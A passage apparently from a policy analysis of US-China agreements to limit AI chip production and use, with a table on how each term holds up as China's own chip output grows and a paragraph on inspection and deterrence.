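| Scheduled shares | Work if the forecast is about right | Need inspectors in Chinese chip plants |
| Limits on factories | Slow the shift itself | Still checkable, but outsiders cannot withhold tools as a penalty |
| Equal limits on use | Stay equal, though secret runs get easier | Still work, with inspectors in data centers |
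| Reviews and notice | Help if they are frequent | Still work |
| Foreign chips or tools in return for limits | Lose value as China's own output grows | No longer an incentive |

Most of these terms could still work without Western supplies if inspectors had access to Chinese factories and data centers. The main penalty for breaking the terms would then be that the other country also stopped complying. That would deter China for as long as it expected to lose an open race, as Kato Tomosaburo expected Japan to in 1921, but much less if China's leaders came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that they could win.
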